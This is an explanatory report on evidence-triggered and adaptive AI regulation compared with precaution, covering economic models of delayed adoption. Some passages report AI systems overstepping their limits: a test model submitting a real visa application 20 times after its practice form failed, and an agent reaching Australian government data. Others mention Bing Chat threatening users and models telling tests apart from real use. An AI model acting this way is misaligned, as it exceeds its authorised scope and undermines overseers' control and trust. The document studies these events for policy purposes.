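# Evidence-Triggered and Adaptive Regulation of AI as an Alternative to Precaution

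## What does regulating on evidence mean, and how does it differ from precaution?

Precaution means restricting an activity because of anticipated harm, before anyone has shown that the harm occurs. Evidence-triggered regulation lets the activity go ahead and imposes new duties only when specified evidence of harm or danger appears. Adaptive regulation is a related approach in which regulators plan from the start to revise the rules, by collecting data, setting review dates or letting rules expire. People who judge the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) to be low or uncertain usually want some mixture of evidence-triggered and adaptive rules. Lawyers would describe most of what they want as ex post (applying after harm, like a damages suit) and most of what they oppose as ex ante (applying before harm, like a licence). These terms fit only loosely, because evidence of danger can trigger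 new duties before any harm occurs.

In 2026 the US government tried both approaches on the same company within four months. On 12 June it ordered Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the company had to disable both models for every customer to be sure of complying. The suspension lasted about three weeks, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026). Officials feared that the models would help attackers, and in particular that hackers could use Mythos's skill at finding software flaws against critical networks, according to the Associated Press in *OpenAI limits its newest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026).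 Later in June OpenAI limited the release of its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to partners that the administration had approved.

The October case ran in the opposite order. An Anthropic model under test had the job of filling in a practice copy of a US government form. The practice copy failed to load, so the model found the real visa application on a State Department website and submitted it there. It did this 20 times across May and August, as Hoefer (2026) recounts in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. The department processed none of the applications and reported no damage to its systems. Anthropic told the department on 8 October, and by the next day the White House's new Super Intelligence Force had announced that AI companies must disclose such incidents and repair any harm. ("Super intelligence", or SI, is the term that US federal agencies now use for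 AI in official documents, on President Trump's instruction; it does not imply superhuman ability.)

It is unclear whether the announcement amounts to a rule. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) relayed a report that the task force called incident reporting mandatory but named no penalty or means of enforcement. *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (MeriTalk, 2026) reported that a week later the task force was still considering mandatory reporting.

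The June order was also not purely precautionary, because it rested on some evidence. Someone had apparently shown officials a jailbreak, a way of getting round Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the technique found only minor, known flaws that other public models could find too. Cowen, who discloses that he advises Anthropic, reports in *A Dangerous Turn in AI Regulation* that the administration said the company had been unwilling to apply necessary patches. The government had not published beforehand which findings would lead to which restrictions. Anthropic objected partly to this, though it accepted that government should be able to block unsafe releases under a statutory process with clear technical grounds. A measure can therefore be both precautionary, because nobody has yet shown the harm, and evidence-triggered, because somebody specified the danger sign in advance. How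 much room there is for such measures depends on the kind of precaution.

### Weak and strong precaution

In *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, Kaivanto (2025) counts more than twenty definitions of precaution and ranks three by strictness. The weak form is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a UN conference in 1992. Under it, where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. It does not specify who has to prove what.

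Strong precaution puts the burden of proof on the innovator. The Wingspread Statement, signed in 1998 by 32 scientists, philosophers, lawyers and activists, does not limit precaution to serious damage or cost-effective measures, and it requires whoever wants to carry on an activity to prove their case. A 2002 wording by the environmental campaigner Brent Blackwelder is stricter and says the activity must stop until scientific evidence shows that the damage will not occur. Kaivanto calls this version "super-strong" and points out that, read literally, it demands 100% certainty. By comparison, Kaivanto puts the criminal courts' standard of "beyond a reasonable doubt" above 99% but short of 100%. For AI policy, the Wingspread and Blackwelder wordings have much the same effect, since both rule out an activity until its proponent has shown it to be safe.

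Regulating on evidence is incompatible with strong precaution. While nobody knows whether a model is dangerous, strong precaution makes the developer wait, whereas an evidence-triggered rule lets the developer go ahead while the regulator watches. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that tests before release do not reliably predict a system's usefulness or risk in the world. Part of the proof of safety can therefore come only from use, which a ban until safety is proven would prevent. Anthropic made a narrower version of this point in June. It suspects that no developer can yet make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks. If so, a government that recalled models over any narrow jailbreak would halt nearly all new releases.

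But supporters of precaution can use the same finding to argue their own case. Bengio and colleagues also report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed in testing. Regulators who wait for evidence would then be waiting while the model is already in use.

Weak precaution causes much less trouble. The Rio principle rules out only one excuse for inaction, the lack of full certainty. A legislature complies with it by deciding today that a certain test result will oblige developers to add safeguards, because it has then acted without full certainty and before any harm. Kaivanto argues that weak precaution is even compatible with a weak "innovation principle", under which lawmakers must count what society loses when a rule holds a technology back. Both principles require regulators to weigh the error of stopping something harmless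 against the error of letting through something harmful. When neither course is clearly right, he sees room for a policy of "wait-and-monitor".

A government violates even the Rio principle if it refuses to act on an irreversible threat until somebody has been hurt, when a cheap measure is available. Some of the firmest opponents of precaution agree. In *The Proper Governance Default for AI*, Thierer (2022) argues for "permissionless innovation", meaning that people may experiment with new technology by default, but he accepts strict precaution for harms that are, for instance, highly probable, irreversible or catastrophic. He thinks autonomous weapons meet this standard but the vast majority of AI does not. Much of the disagreement over precaution is about which uses of AI do.

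### Four ideas under one name

"Regulating on evidence" can mean at least four different policies. The simplest is to act after harm occurs, when a court awards damages or a legislature passes a law.

A trigger is an event, measurement or finding that activates a duty or a restriction, and it need not involve harm. It might be a test result showing that a model can break into a bank's network. It might also be an incident (an event that caused harm or breached a control) or a near miss (an event that could have become an incident but did not). The 20 visa applications were an incident because a control failed. If the real website had also been down, they would have been a near miss, and a well-drafted trigger could cover either.

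When rules are revised on a schedule, the legislature or agency has to review each rule by a set date or let it lapse, even if nothing bad has happened. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) recommends this kind of adaptive regulation as the default for new technologies, because information about them is scarce at first and keeps changing. The paper treats extreme "tail" risks separately, recommending that regulators specify them and plan for them through scenarios before they appear.

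Resilience is the ability of a society or system to withstand harm, adapt to it and recover. Bengio and colleagues include stronger critical infrastructure, tools that detect AI-generated content and institutions that can respond to new threats. They argue that resilience is needed because other safeguards will probably fail to prevent some incidents.

The distinctions matter once the objections start. "It will come too late" is a serious charge against acting after harm and a much weaker one against a trigger tied to test results. Such a trigger fails if nobody thought to measure the right thing, which makes no difference to a hospital that can run on paper for a week. But then the hospital's paper forms do nothing to make an AI developer more careful. The tools on offer also bind different people:

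| Tool | When it acts | On whom |
|---|---|---|
| Licence or vetting before release (precaution, for comparison) | Before release | Developers |
| Incident reporting | After an incident or near miss, ideally before a worse one | Developers, and the officials who receive the reports |
| Liability | After harm, though the prospect of a suit works earlier | Whoever is legally responsible for the harm |
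| Sector regulators | Before and after harm, within one industry | Firms that sell or use AI in medicine, banking and so on |
| Investment in resilience | Before harm; it pays off during and after | Possible victims, such as utilities and hospitals |
| Rules with triggers | When the specified evidence appears | Developers that the rule covers |
| Rules with review or expiry dates | On the date | The legislature or agency that made the rule |

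The newest American state laws apply to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and puts its heaviest duties on companies with revenue above $500 million a year, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). These companies must report critical safety incidents, a category defined in law. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) gives the deadlines as 72 hours in New York and 15 days under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026. Congress has several proposals of its own, but none had become law when Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* surveyed them.

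Every regulatory tool that works through the developer is less effective for open-weight models, because anyone can download, run and modify their trained parameters, and nobody can recall the copies.

### Where the argument comes from

The British scholar David Collingridge gave the problem its classic form in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, society can still change its course but knows too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, control has become "costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution. Late control is hard partly for political reasons. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review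 article on the dilemma, the difficulty comes from constituencies that grow up around a technology and have an interest in keeping it.

As Genus and Stirling summarise it, Collingridge's response to his dilemma was to make decisions that people can correct later, keep several technical options open, and favour systems whose performance suffers little from error. This differs from the case for acting early that a quick reading of the dilemma suggests. If he was right, waiting for evidence is defensible as long as the technology stays correctable in the meantime. A model that runs on its developer's own servers meets that condition fairly well, as Anthropic showed when it took Fable 5 offline for everyone, but an open-weight model does not.

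In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky contrasted anticipation, which means predicting dangers and preventing them before they do damage, with resilience, which means coping with dangers once they appear and learning from them. He thought anticipation suited dangers that people understood well. For other dangers he preferred resilience, because resources used to guard against the wrong danger are unavailable for dealing with the real one. This preference assumes that society can recover and learn from the harm, so it is much less persuasive when the harm is irreversible.

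Bengio and colleagues named this problem the "evidence dilemma", the term now used in AI policy. AI systems change quickly, while evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess. Policymakers may entrench ineffective measures if they act too early, or leave society exposed to harm if they wait for conclusive evidence. The report does not take a position on policy.

In *Trust but Verify*, Singer and colleagues (2026) see California's SB 53 as an attempt to ease the dilemma, because the law makes companies disclose how they manage risks and so produces evidence for later laws. This is awkward for anyone who wants no regulation before evidence, because the duty to produce the evidence is itself regulation and has to come first.

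### The response lag

Any regime that waits for evidence runs some distance behind events. The response lag is the time from a failure to an effective remedy, and it is the sum of five delays:

> failure → **detecting** → someone notices → **reporting** → the authorities know → **analysing** → the cause is clear → **making a rule** → a duty is in force → **complying** → effective remedy

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained access to data from Services Australia, an Australian government agency, and from three other systems. The company learned of this in August and told the government in mid-September, according to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, which relayed reporting by The Guardian. An urgent review followed, and in November the government accepted all 18 of its recommendations, one of which is to consider making such reports compulsory. Detection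 therefore took about two months, reporting between two and six weeks, and the review up to two months. Five months after the breach, Australia had a plan for rules but had not yet adopted any. The prime minister called the privacy consequences minor, so the delay probably did little harm this time.

Deadlines in reporting laws shorten only one of the five delays. According to Infobae, New York's 72-hour deadline starts running when a company determines that an incident has happened or learns facts that make it reasonable to think so. In the Australian case, such a deadline would have saved a few weeks in August and September but would not have shortened the two months before that.

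Detection and reporting can also fail altogether. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that the public learned of recent incidents only through independent research and through disclosures by companies and government evaluators, although several jurisdictions already required reporting.

Writing a trigger into law beforehand can also shorten the delay between a failure and the regulation that responds to it, because most of the rule-making is done before the failure. Resilience reduces the harm done in each week of that delay without shortening it.

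How much delay is tolerable depends on the harm. The first of the visa applications went unreported from May to October, but it had very little effect because nobody processed it. An attack that lasts a weekend could be over before anyone detects it, and if the damage is permanent, a later remedy can only help the next victims.

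## Who favours waiting for evidence, and why?

The people who want AI regulation to wait for evidence became a recognisable camp in 2024, during a fight over California's SB 1047, a bill covering models that cost more than $100 million to train. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, explained in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024) that developers would have to test these models for the ability to cause catastrophic harm and, if they found it, take reasonable steps to reduce the danger. They would not need a licence. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024) lists Google, Mozilla and eight of California's Democratic members of Congress as opponents.

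Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the science committee of the US House of Representatives, made the case for waiting in a letter to Wiener (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She argued that legislators should deal with demonstrable risks, and that nobody had demonstrated the catastrophic ones. She saw "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties or weapons from advanced models, but ample evidence of discrimination and misinformation. The standard tests the bill depended on also did not exist yet. She concluded that the legislature should put the bill aside for further study.

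Wiener replied that OpenAI and Anthropic had both named chemical, biological and nuclear weapons as a possible threat from their own models. He argued that if legislators wait until standards are completely clear, they will never legislate.

Lofgren and Wiener disagreed partly because Lofgren counted harm that had already happened as evidence, while Wiener counted signs of dangerous capability. By Wiener's standard, SB 1047 was partly evidence-triggered, since the duty to reduce a danger began only once a test had found it. Newsom stood between them. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he agreed that California should not wait for a major catastrophe, but he wanted any law to be based on an empirical analysis of where AI capabilities were heading. He also objected to the bill selecting models by cost and size, because a small specialised model might be just as dangerous.

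### The argument from unreliable probabilities

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have made the fullest argument for restraint. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, compares AI to electricity and the internet. They expect its effects to be large but slow, because products, organisations and habits take decades to change. They argue that most benefits and harms come when people put AI to use, which leaves governments time to respond. They admit that this forecast may be wrong, and they designed their policy argument to hold even if it is.

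They made the core of that argument in 2024, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. Laid out as premises and a conclusion, it goes roughly like this:

1. A government should not limit people's freedom on the strength of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.
2. The case for restricting AI development depends on estimates that AI has a substantial chance of causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe.
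3. Such an estimate can persuade a reasonable sceptic only if it comes from a record of similar events, from a reliable model of the process, or from a forecaster with proven skill at such questions.
4. Estimates of catastrophe from AI have none of these.
5. Therefore they cannot justify restricting AI development.

Most of the essay argues that the estimates have no sound basis. Car insurers can estimate risk because they have data on similar drivers. Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids because the physics is known and thousands of small impacts indicate how often large ones should occur. Nothing comparable exists for losing control of a superhuman machine, so forecasters rely on judgement, and their estimates differ widely. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the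 median forecasting specialist put it at 0.38%. The AI expert at the 75th percentile said 12%, and the forecasting specialist at the 25th percentile gave a number very close to zero.

Track records cannot settle who is right, Narayanan and Kapoor argue. In their example, two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one never reports less than 1%. She therefore overstates the probability of a one-in-a-million catastrophe by a factor of 10,000. But only about one event in a hundred is rare enough for her floor to matter, and each of those worsens her score only slightly. With a floor of ε, the average gap between the two forecasters' scores is about ε² under the logarithmic scoring rule, while the random noise in an average of N forecasts shrinks only in proportion to 1/√N. Telling the two apart therefore requires on the order of 1/ε⁴ forecasts, or a hundred million for a 1%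 floor. Under the Brier score, another common rule, it requires about 1/ε⁶, or a trillion.

This is a strong argument against any policy that depends on a particular number, but a weaker one for leaving AI unrestricted. Commenting on the essay at AI Snake Oil, Aryeh Englander asked how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary and would probably make things worse if nobody can estimate the risk. The essay has a partial answer in a footnote, where they put the burden of evidence on whoever wants to limit freedom. Their conclusion therefore depends heavily on the principle about freedom, which is a view about legitimate government and does not follow from anything about forecasting. Someone could accept all the arithmetic and still reply that releasing a dangerous model imposes something on people who never agreed to it.

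Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should act while they wait for evidence. Their 2025 essay calls catastrophic misalignment (an AI system acting against its developer's or user's intent, with disastrous results) a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could find out. Early in 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements resolved the question. If misalignment is like the asteroid, it makes sense to fund measurement first. So they favour research funding, monitoring of AI use, transparency requirements, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers, all of which help whichever view of AI is right. They also favour investment in resilience. The comparison is imperfect, though, because astronomers can measure an asteroid from a distance, while much of the evidence about AI comes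 from building and using the systems.

Those who favour waiting for evidence also expect a system that follows instructions too literally to fail in low-stakes tests long before anyone gives it consequential work. The visa applications of 2026 only partly fit this expectation, because the model failed in a low-stakes test but the test reached a real government website.

### Permission by default, and rules for particular uses

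Thierer reaches a similar policy without an argument about probabilities. He argues in *The Proper Governance Default for AI* that people discover a technology's failures, and how to fix them, mainly by using it, and that rules which forbid use until somebody has proven safety cut off this learning. Such rules also miss the harms that nobody predicted. He therefore favours a default of permissionless innovation, under which the law deals with harm afterwards, through damages suits, product recalls and consumer protection. He would require anyone who wants a restriction to justify it with an analysis of risks, costs and benefits.

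He also worries that rules stay in force after the reasons for them have gone, and cites a Deloitte survey which found that agencies had never updated 68% of US federal regulations. That finding supports adaptive regulation at least as well as it supports having fewer rules.

The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, makes a narrower case in *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024). It distinguishes large language models from the older kinds of AI that regulators had in mind when they wrote risk-management rules. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, classifies applications by their anticipated risk before they reach the market. AEI considers this method a poor fit for language models and recommends regulating specific applications case by case. A coalition letter in the R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider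 Vetoing SB 1047* similarly objected that the bill regulated the development of models instead of their misuse.

Rules for particular uses work best when the harm comes from a use that someone already regulates. Rules for medical devices or loan decisions would not cover a chatbot that helps someone make a pathogen. In a letter to the speaker of California's assembly, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) proposed addressing that risk through federal rules on the physical tools needed to make biological weapons, because a state law could not stop people from getting a model over the internet.

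### Optimists and pessimists on the same side

Opponents of early restrictions have quite different outlooks. Lofgren wants more regulation of the harms she considers proven, such as deepfakes and discrimination. Newsom pointed out that he had signed over a dozen AI bills in the month before his veto. Thierer would rely mostly on existing laws. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the label of AI sceptics and think that if AI is a normal technology, inequality, surveillance and job losses deserve more attention than extinction.

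Some people who rate the risk high also want rules that change with the evidence. Wiener called the dangers behind SB 1047 severe and tangible, yet he tied the bill to outside standards and industry practice so that its requirements could develop with the science. In a later guide on their renamed newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor report many areas of agreement with the *AI 2027* team, which wrote a widely read forecast of imminent superintelligence, and say that the two sides were drafting a joint statement. How dangerous someone thinks AI is therefore is a poor guide to whether they support adaptive rules, though it is probably a better guide to which duties they would impose in the meantime.

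### Does waiting produce the evidence?

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that demanding too much evidence before acting can make the evidence harder to get. They do not object to evidence itself. They reason that the existing evidence about AI is a biased sample that tends to hide harm, so a government that acts only on what is already known will systematically neglect some risks, however long it waits.

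Some harms are much easier to measure than others, which is one source of bias. Developers can fairly easily train a language model not to insult a demographic group, because insults are easy to spot. The same models still describe different groups in subtly different ways, and a regulator who waits for clear measurements will deal with the insults and miss these subtler differences. Harms without precedent are even harder to measure. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine times without disaster before it exploded in 1986, and this record helped engineers discount the warnings.

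Companies also control much of the evidence. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening some of its users. Microsoft patched the product but, according to Casper and colleagues, never published a report on what had gone wrong. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to write dangers down, because the documents may turn up in court. Technology companies have at some point funded or employed most academic computer scientists. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a 2024 article with seventeen authors, called for strong evidence before any far-reaching rules. Casper and colleagues say that five of the seventeen had industry ties that the article did not disclose. A note later added to the article says that several authors had unlisted affiliations, but does not name them.

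They argue that industries have used the demand for proof to delay regulation of tobacco, acid rain, ozone-depleting chemicals and fossil fuels. They print three quotations with the subject blacked out and invite readers to guess the sources. One comes from a cancer doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, one from a 1990 paper by Fred Singer against action on climate change, and one from a 2024 letter by Lofgren and other members of Congress about SB 1047. They also quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who came to regard the demand for scientific proof as "always a formula for inaction and delay".

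The quotations sound alike, but by 1965 the US Surgeon General had already concluded that smoking caused lung cancer in men, so the tobacco industry was disputing a harm that scientists had measured. Nobody has measured a catastrophe from AI. Ozone is a closer match, because scientists predicted the damage before they detected it, and the prediction led people to look for it. The ozone case is a good reason to look for harm from AI early, but it is less clearly a reason to restrict AI early, and Casper and colleagues do not claim that it is.

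Their proposal depends on a distinction between substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, and process rules, which govern how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, while a duty to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate, though not always decisive, reason to postpone a substantive rule. They draw the opposite conclusion about process rules, because governments come to understand the risks through those rules.

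They list 15 goals of this kind. Governments would set up institutes to study AI and keep a register of frontier models. Developers would assess risks, report incidents, admit independent assessors, monitor how people use their models after release, and document their security, computing resources and shutdown procedures. Courts could compare one company's documents with those of its competitors, so careless or missing paperwork would count against it in a lawsuit. In February 2025 the paper judged that the United States had fully met only one of the 15 goals, by having a government AI institute. State laws such as California's SB 53 have since taken up some of the others.

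Industry could object that disclosure requirements are a burden and the first step towards heavier regulation. Casper and colleagues answer that paperwork is far less of a burden than a ban, and that the leading developers had already promised to do much of it. If legislators later go further because of what is disclosed, Casper and colleagues see that as democracy working properly.

Several of the people the paper criticises agree with much of it. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend many of the same measures under the name of "evidence-seeking policies". Lofgren and Eshoo supported the whistleblower protections in SB 1047 and welcomed its public reporting requirements. The paper is therefore only partly fair to their stated views. It describes the political outcome better, because Newsom's veto blocked the reporting requirements along with the rest of the bill.

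Defenders of waiting have a stronger reply to proposals for restrictions, because the case for restricting AI also rests on weak evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that forecasts of catastrophe run high because people who already worry about AI are more likely to take up forecasting it, and they note that few participants in the 2022 tournament changed their minds. The harms of a restriction are also hard to measure, since they include medicines and products that nobody goes on to invent, which are at least as hard to count as subtle bias in a chatbot. Casper and colleagues make a convincing case for collecting evidence now, but it does not settle whether a government should restrict anything while the evidence comes in.

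### Thompson's objection

In May 2026 the American journalist Derek Thompson praised Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* as one of the best and wisest things he had read about AI, and then asked what would follow if it was wrong. His article, *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, mentions an estimate by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, that there is a 60% chance AI will be building better versions of itself by 2028. Narayanan and Kapoor consider forecasts like this baseless, although they concede in their guide that such self-improvement would make their thesis more likely to be wrong.

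Kapoor and Narayanan answered in another essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. By their account, Thompson accepts that AI will change the job market slowly, but argues that it develops abilities even its developers did not expect, including some that help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. In his view, this makes AI different from earlier technologies and justifies "extraordinary" government action, such as stopping companies from selling products that are too dangerous. Kapoor and Narayanan accept part of his argument. They agree that the slow spread of AI through the economy offers no protection against misuse, because an attacker does not have to wait for a large organisation to change its habits.

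Since Thompson had not defined extraordinary action, they did so themselves, with three marks:

- It is precautionary, restricting an activity because of harm that somebody anticipates. This counts for more when a less restrictive alternative exists.
- It limits the liberty of people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as the maker of a tool that criminals misuse.
- It bypasses the normal process of government, for example through an emergency declaration or an executive order.

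A measure with more of these marks needs a stronger justification. The June 2026 order against Anthropic arguably had all three, although it rested on some evidence. SB 1047 had at most two, because a legislature had debated and passed it.

Kapoor and Narayanan think that extraordinary measures would have large downsides and achieve little. Controls on nuclear weapons work as well as they do because enriched uranium is scarce. AI has no such bottleneck, and they estimate that publicly available models trail the best ones by a few months at most. To keep dangerous abilities out of circulation for longer, a government would have to restrict open-weight models and even paid access to capable ones. They compare this to the US government's attempt to restrict encryption software, which included a criminal investigation of a programmer under an arms export law. The government later gave way, and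 encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. The example favours their argument, but they acknowledge that society has sometimes accepted greater government powers in response to a new technology, as it did after terrorists began using dynamite.

The two sides end up closer than the word "extraordinary" suggests. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that limiting access to the most advanced systems might help in the short run. They regard voluntary testing before release as a mild intervention that could give defenders time to prepare, and they expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk. The two sides still disagree about the value of a few months' delay, which depends mainly on whether hospitals use the time to repair their software.

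Kapoor and Narayanan are not optimistic on that point. Their preferred course needs new laws, money and cooperation between many agencies, and they say the US federal government has a poor record on all three. If it does not improve, they expect policymakers to be forced into the extraordinary measures that the two oppose.

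## When is it better to deploy first and learn?

Economists have studied the value of delay since the 1970s, at first for decisions about wild land. A government can preserve a valley this year and still build on it next year, but once it builds, it cannot get the valley back. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) showed that if information about the consequences will arrive later, preserving the valley has an extra value, because the government stays free to use that information. *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets* (Henry, 1974) reached a similar result. This extra value is called quasi-option value, and the OECD defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It requires uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn, but not risk aversion, so it arises even for someone who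 cares only about the average outcome.

*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the result holds more widely than economists had recognised, but fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption from one period to another. The result also depends on where the information comes from. Hanemann (1985) pointed out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher had assumed "independent learning", in which information arrives with time whether or not anybody builds. Two economic models of AI lead to nearly opposite recommendations, largely because they differ on this assumption.

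### If time reveals the harm

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy of many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may be harmful. If it is, a "disaster" reveals this at a random date, and every sector then using the technology begins to suffer damage, which is greater the more capable the technology has become. Only some of these sectors can switch back. The date of the disaster does not depend on how many sectors have adopted the technology, so each year without a disaster makes society more confident that the technology is safe, even if hardly anyone is using it.

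In this model a sector should switch when

> gain now > μ × λ × η × L

where μ is the current probability that the technology is harmful, λ is the yearly rate at which the disaster arrives if it is, η is the probability that the sector cannot switch back, and L is the total loss, discounted to the present, from being stuck with the harmful technology instead of the old one. If η is zero, the right-hand side disappears and the sector should switch as soon as the new technology is more productive. The whole case for delay in this model comes from irreversibility.

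Acemoglu and Lensman conclude that adoption should be gradual, beginning in the sectors with the least to lose and speeding up once society is fairly sure that no disaster is coming. In their numerical example, the initial chance of harm is 20%, any disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average, half of the adopting sectors cannot switch back to the old technology, and the damage is one to five times a sector's output. If the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, full adoption takes about 40 years, by which time the estimated chance of harm has fallen to about 3%. If it improves by 3.8% a year, full adoption takes almost 60 years. Faster improvement slows adoption in the model because the potential damage grows with the technology's abilities. Much of the technology's value also lies far in the future, so a short delay sacrifices relatively little of it.

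Acemoglu and Lensman call this a first attempt, and the exact numbers of years deserve little weight. *Dark Speculation* (2025) points out that their regulator has to know or estimate the size of the damage beforehand, and asks what happens if the regulator greatly overestimates it. They do consider uncertain damage and find that any chance of large damage lengthens the best delay. That will not reassure anyone who, like Narayanan and Kapoor, thinks estimates of catastrophe have no sound basis.

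### If only use reveals the harm

Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, changed the assumption about learning. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) uses a model with two periods. If a technology is harmful, the probability of discovering this in the first period equals the share of the economy that uses it, so nobody learns anything if nobody uses it. Gans calls the alternative, in which knowledge comes without use, "lab learning".

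His results depend on whether adoption is reversible and on what the regulator believed at the start. An optimist here is someone who would expect a net benefit from the technology even without learning any more about it. Compared with a world in which nobody can learn, the chance to learn changes the best rate of adoption in the first period as follows:

| | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
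|---|---|---|
| **Learning through use** | Faster | Slower for an optimist, faster for many pessimists |
| **Learning without use** | No change | Slower for an optimist, no change for a pessimist |

*Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of his work, says that the precautionary argument is "turned on its head" when only real use reveals harm. This is true of the upper left cell, but in the upper right cell an optimist should still slow down.

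Some harms are easier to study before deployment than others. Gans thinks laboratories work well for drugs and building materials, which behave much the same outside the laboratory, and less well where people react to the technology. In his example of schools, a chatbot that makes homework hard to grade may demotivate students at first but give them better ways to learn over several years, and a short trial would catch only the first effect. By contrast, testers can at least partly study, before a model is released, whether it helps someone break into a network.

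Acemoglu and Lensman also use schools as an example, but to illustrate irreversibility. They suggest that once language models are widely used in secondary education, it may be impossible to remove them even if they clearly harm learning. If both papers are right about schools, the harm becomes visible only after the models are in use, and by then they are hard to remove. Schools therefore belong in the upper right cell, where even an optimist should be careful under Gans's own model.

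### A worked example

In an invented example that uses Gans's assumptions, a technology is worth 10 in each of two periods if people use it. There is a 5% chance that it also causes harm of 150 in each period of use. The expected harm is 5% of 150, or 7.5, so a period of use without further information is worth 10 − 7.5 = 2.5.

Suppose a government allows deployment and can withdraw the technology if it detects harm. The first period is worth 2.5. By the second period, the government knows whether the technology is harmful. It has a 95% chance of getting 10 and a 5% chance of withdrawing the technology and getting nothing, so the second period is worth 9.5 on average. If the government cannot withdraw the technology, the second period is worth only 2.5. Waiting gives up the first period's value, and the value of the second then depends on whether the government learns anything while it waits.

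| Course | First period | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy, and withdraw if harmful | 2.5 | 9.5 | 12 |
| Wait, and learn without use | 0 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Deploy with no way back | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Wait, and learn nothing | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Information raises the value of the second period from 2.5 to 9.5 if the government can still act on it. This difference of 7 is the quasi-option value. If deployment is irreversible, as it is when a developer publishes a model's weights, deploying is worth 5. Waiting is worth 9.5 when the government counts the chance to learn and 2.5 when it doesn't, so a government that ignores that chance deploys even though waiting is worth more. If the government can withdraw the technology, it can deploy at once and still act on what it learns.

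Deployment can also be partial. Suppose use is irreversible, only use reveals harm, and the chance of detecting harm equals the share of the economy using the technology. The best first step is then to let about two-thirds of the economy adopt it. This is worth about 5.7, compared with 5 if everyone adopts and 2.5 if no one does.

Gans's more surprising result is that even a pessimist may want to deploy. If the chance of harm is 10%, the first period loses 5 on average. But if the government can withdraw the technology, the second period is worth 9, so deploying is worth 4 overall. If the government can learn only from use, the alternative is never to deploy, which is worth zero. In effect, the government accepts an average first-period loss of 5 to get the information. If it could learn the same thing in a laboratory, it should wait, because waiting would be worth 9.

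### What if nobody notices the harm?

So far the government has always detected harm by the end of the first period. Real harm may be slow, hidden or hard to trace to its cause. Let p be the probability that the government detects it in time. When it fails to, the technology stays in use for the second period and makes a net loss of 150 − 10 = 140. The chance of this is 5% × (1 − p), so deploying first is worth

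> 12 − 0.05 × (1 − p) × 140 = 5 + 7p

Waiting and learning without use is worth 9.5, so deploying first is better only if 5 + 7p is greater than 9.5, which means that p must be above about 64%. At that threshold, monitoring would still miss more than one harmful technology in three, but a government that had seen no harm in the first period would put the chance of harm at just under 2% and feel quite safe.

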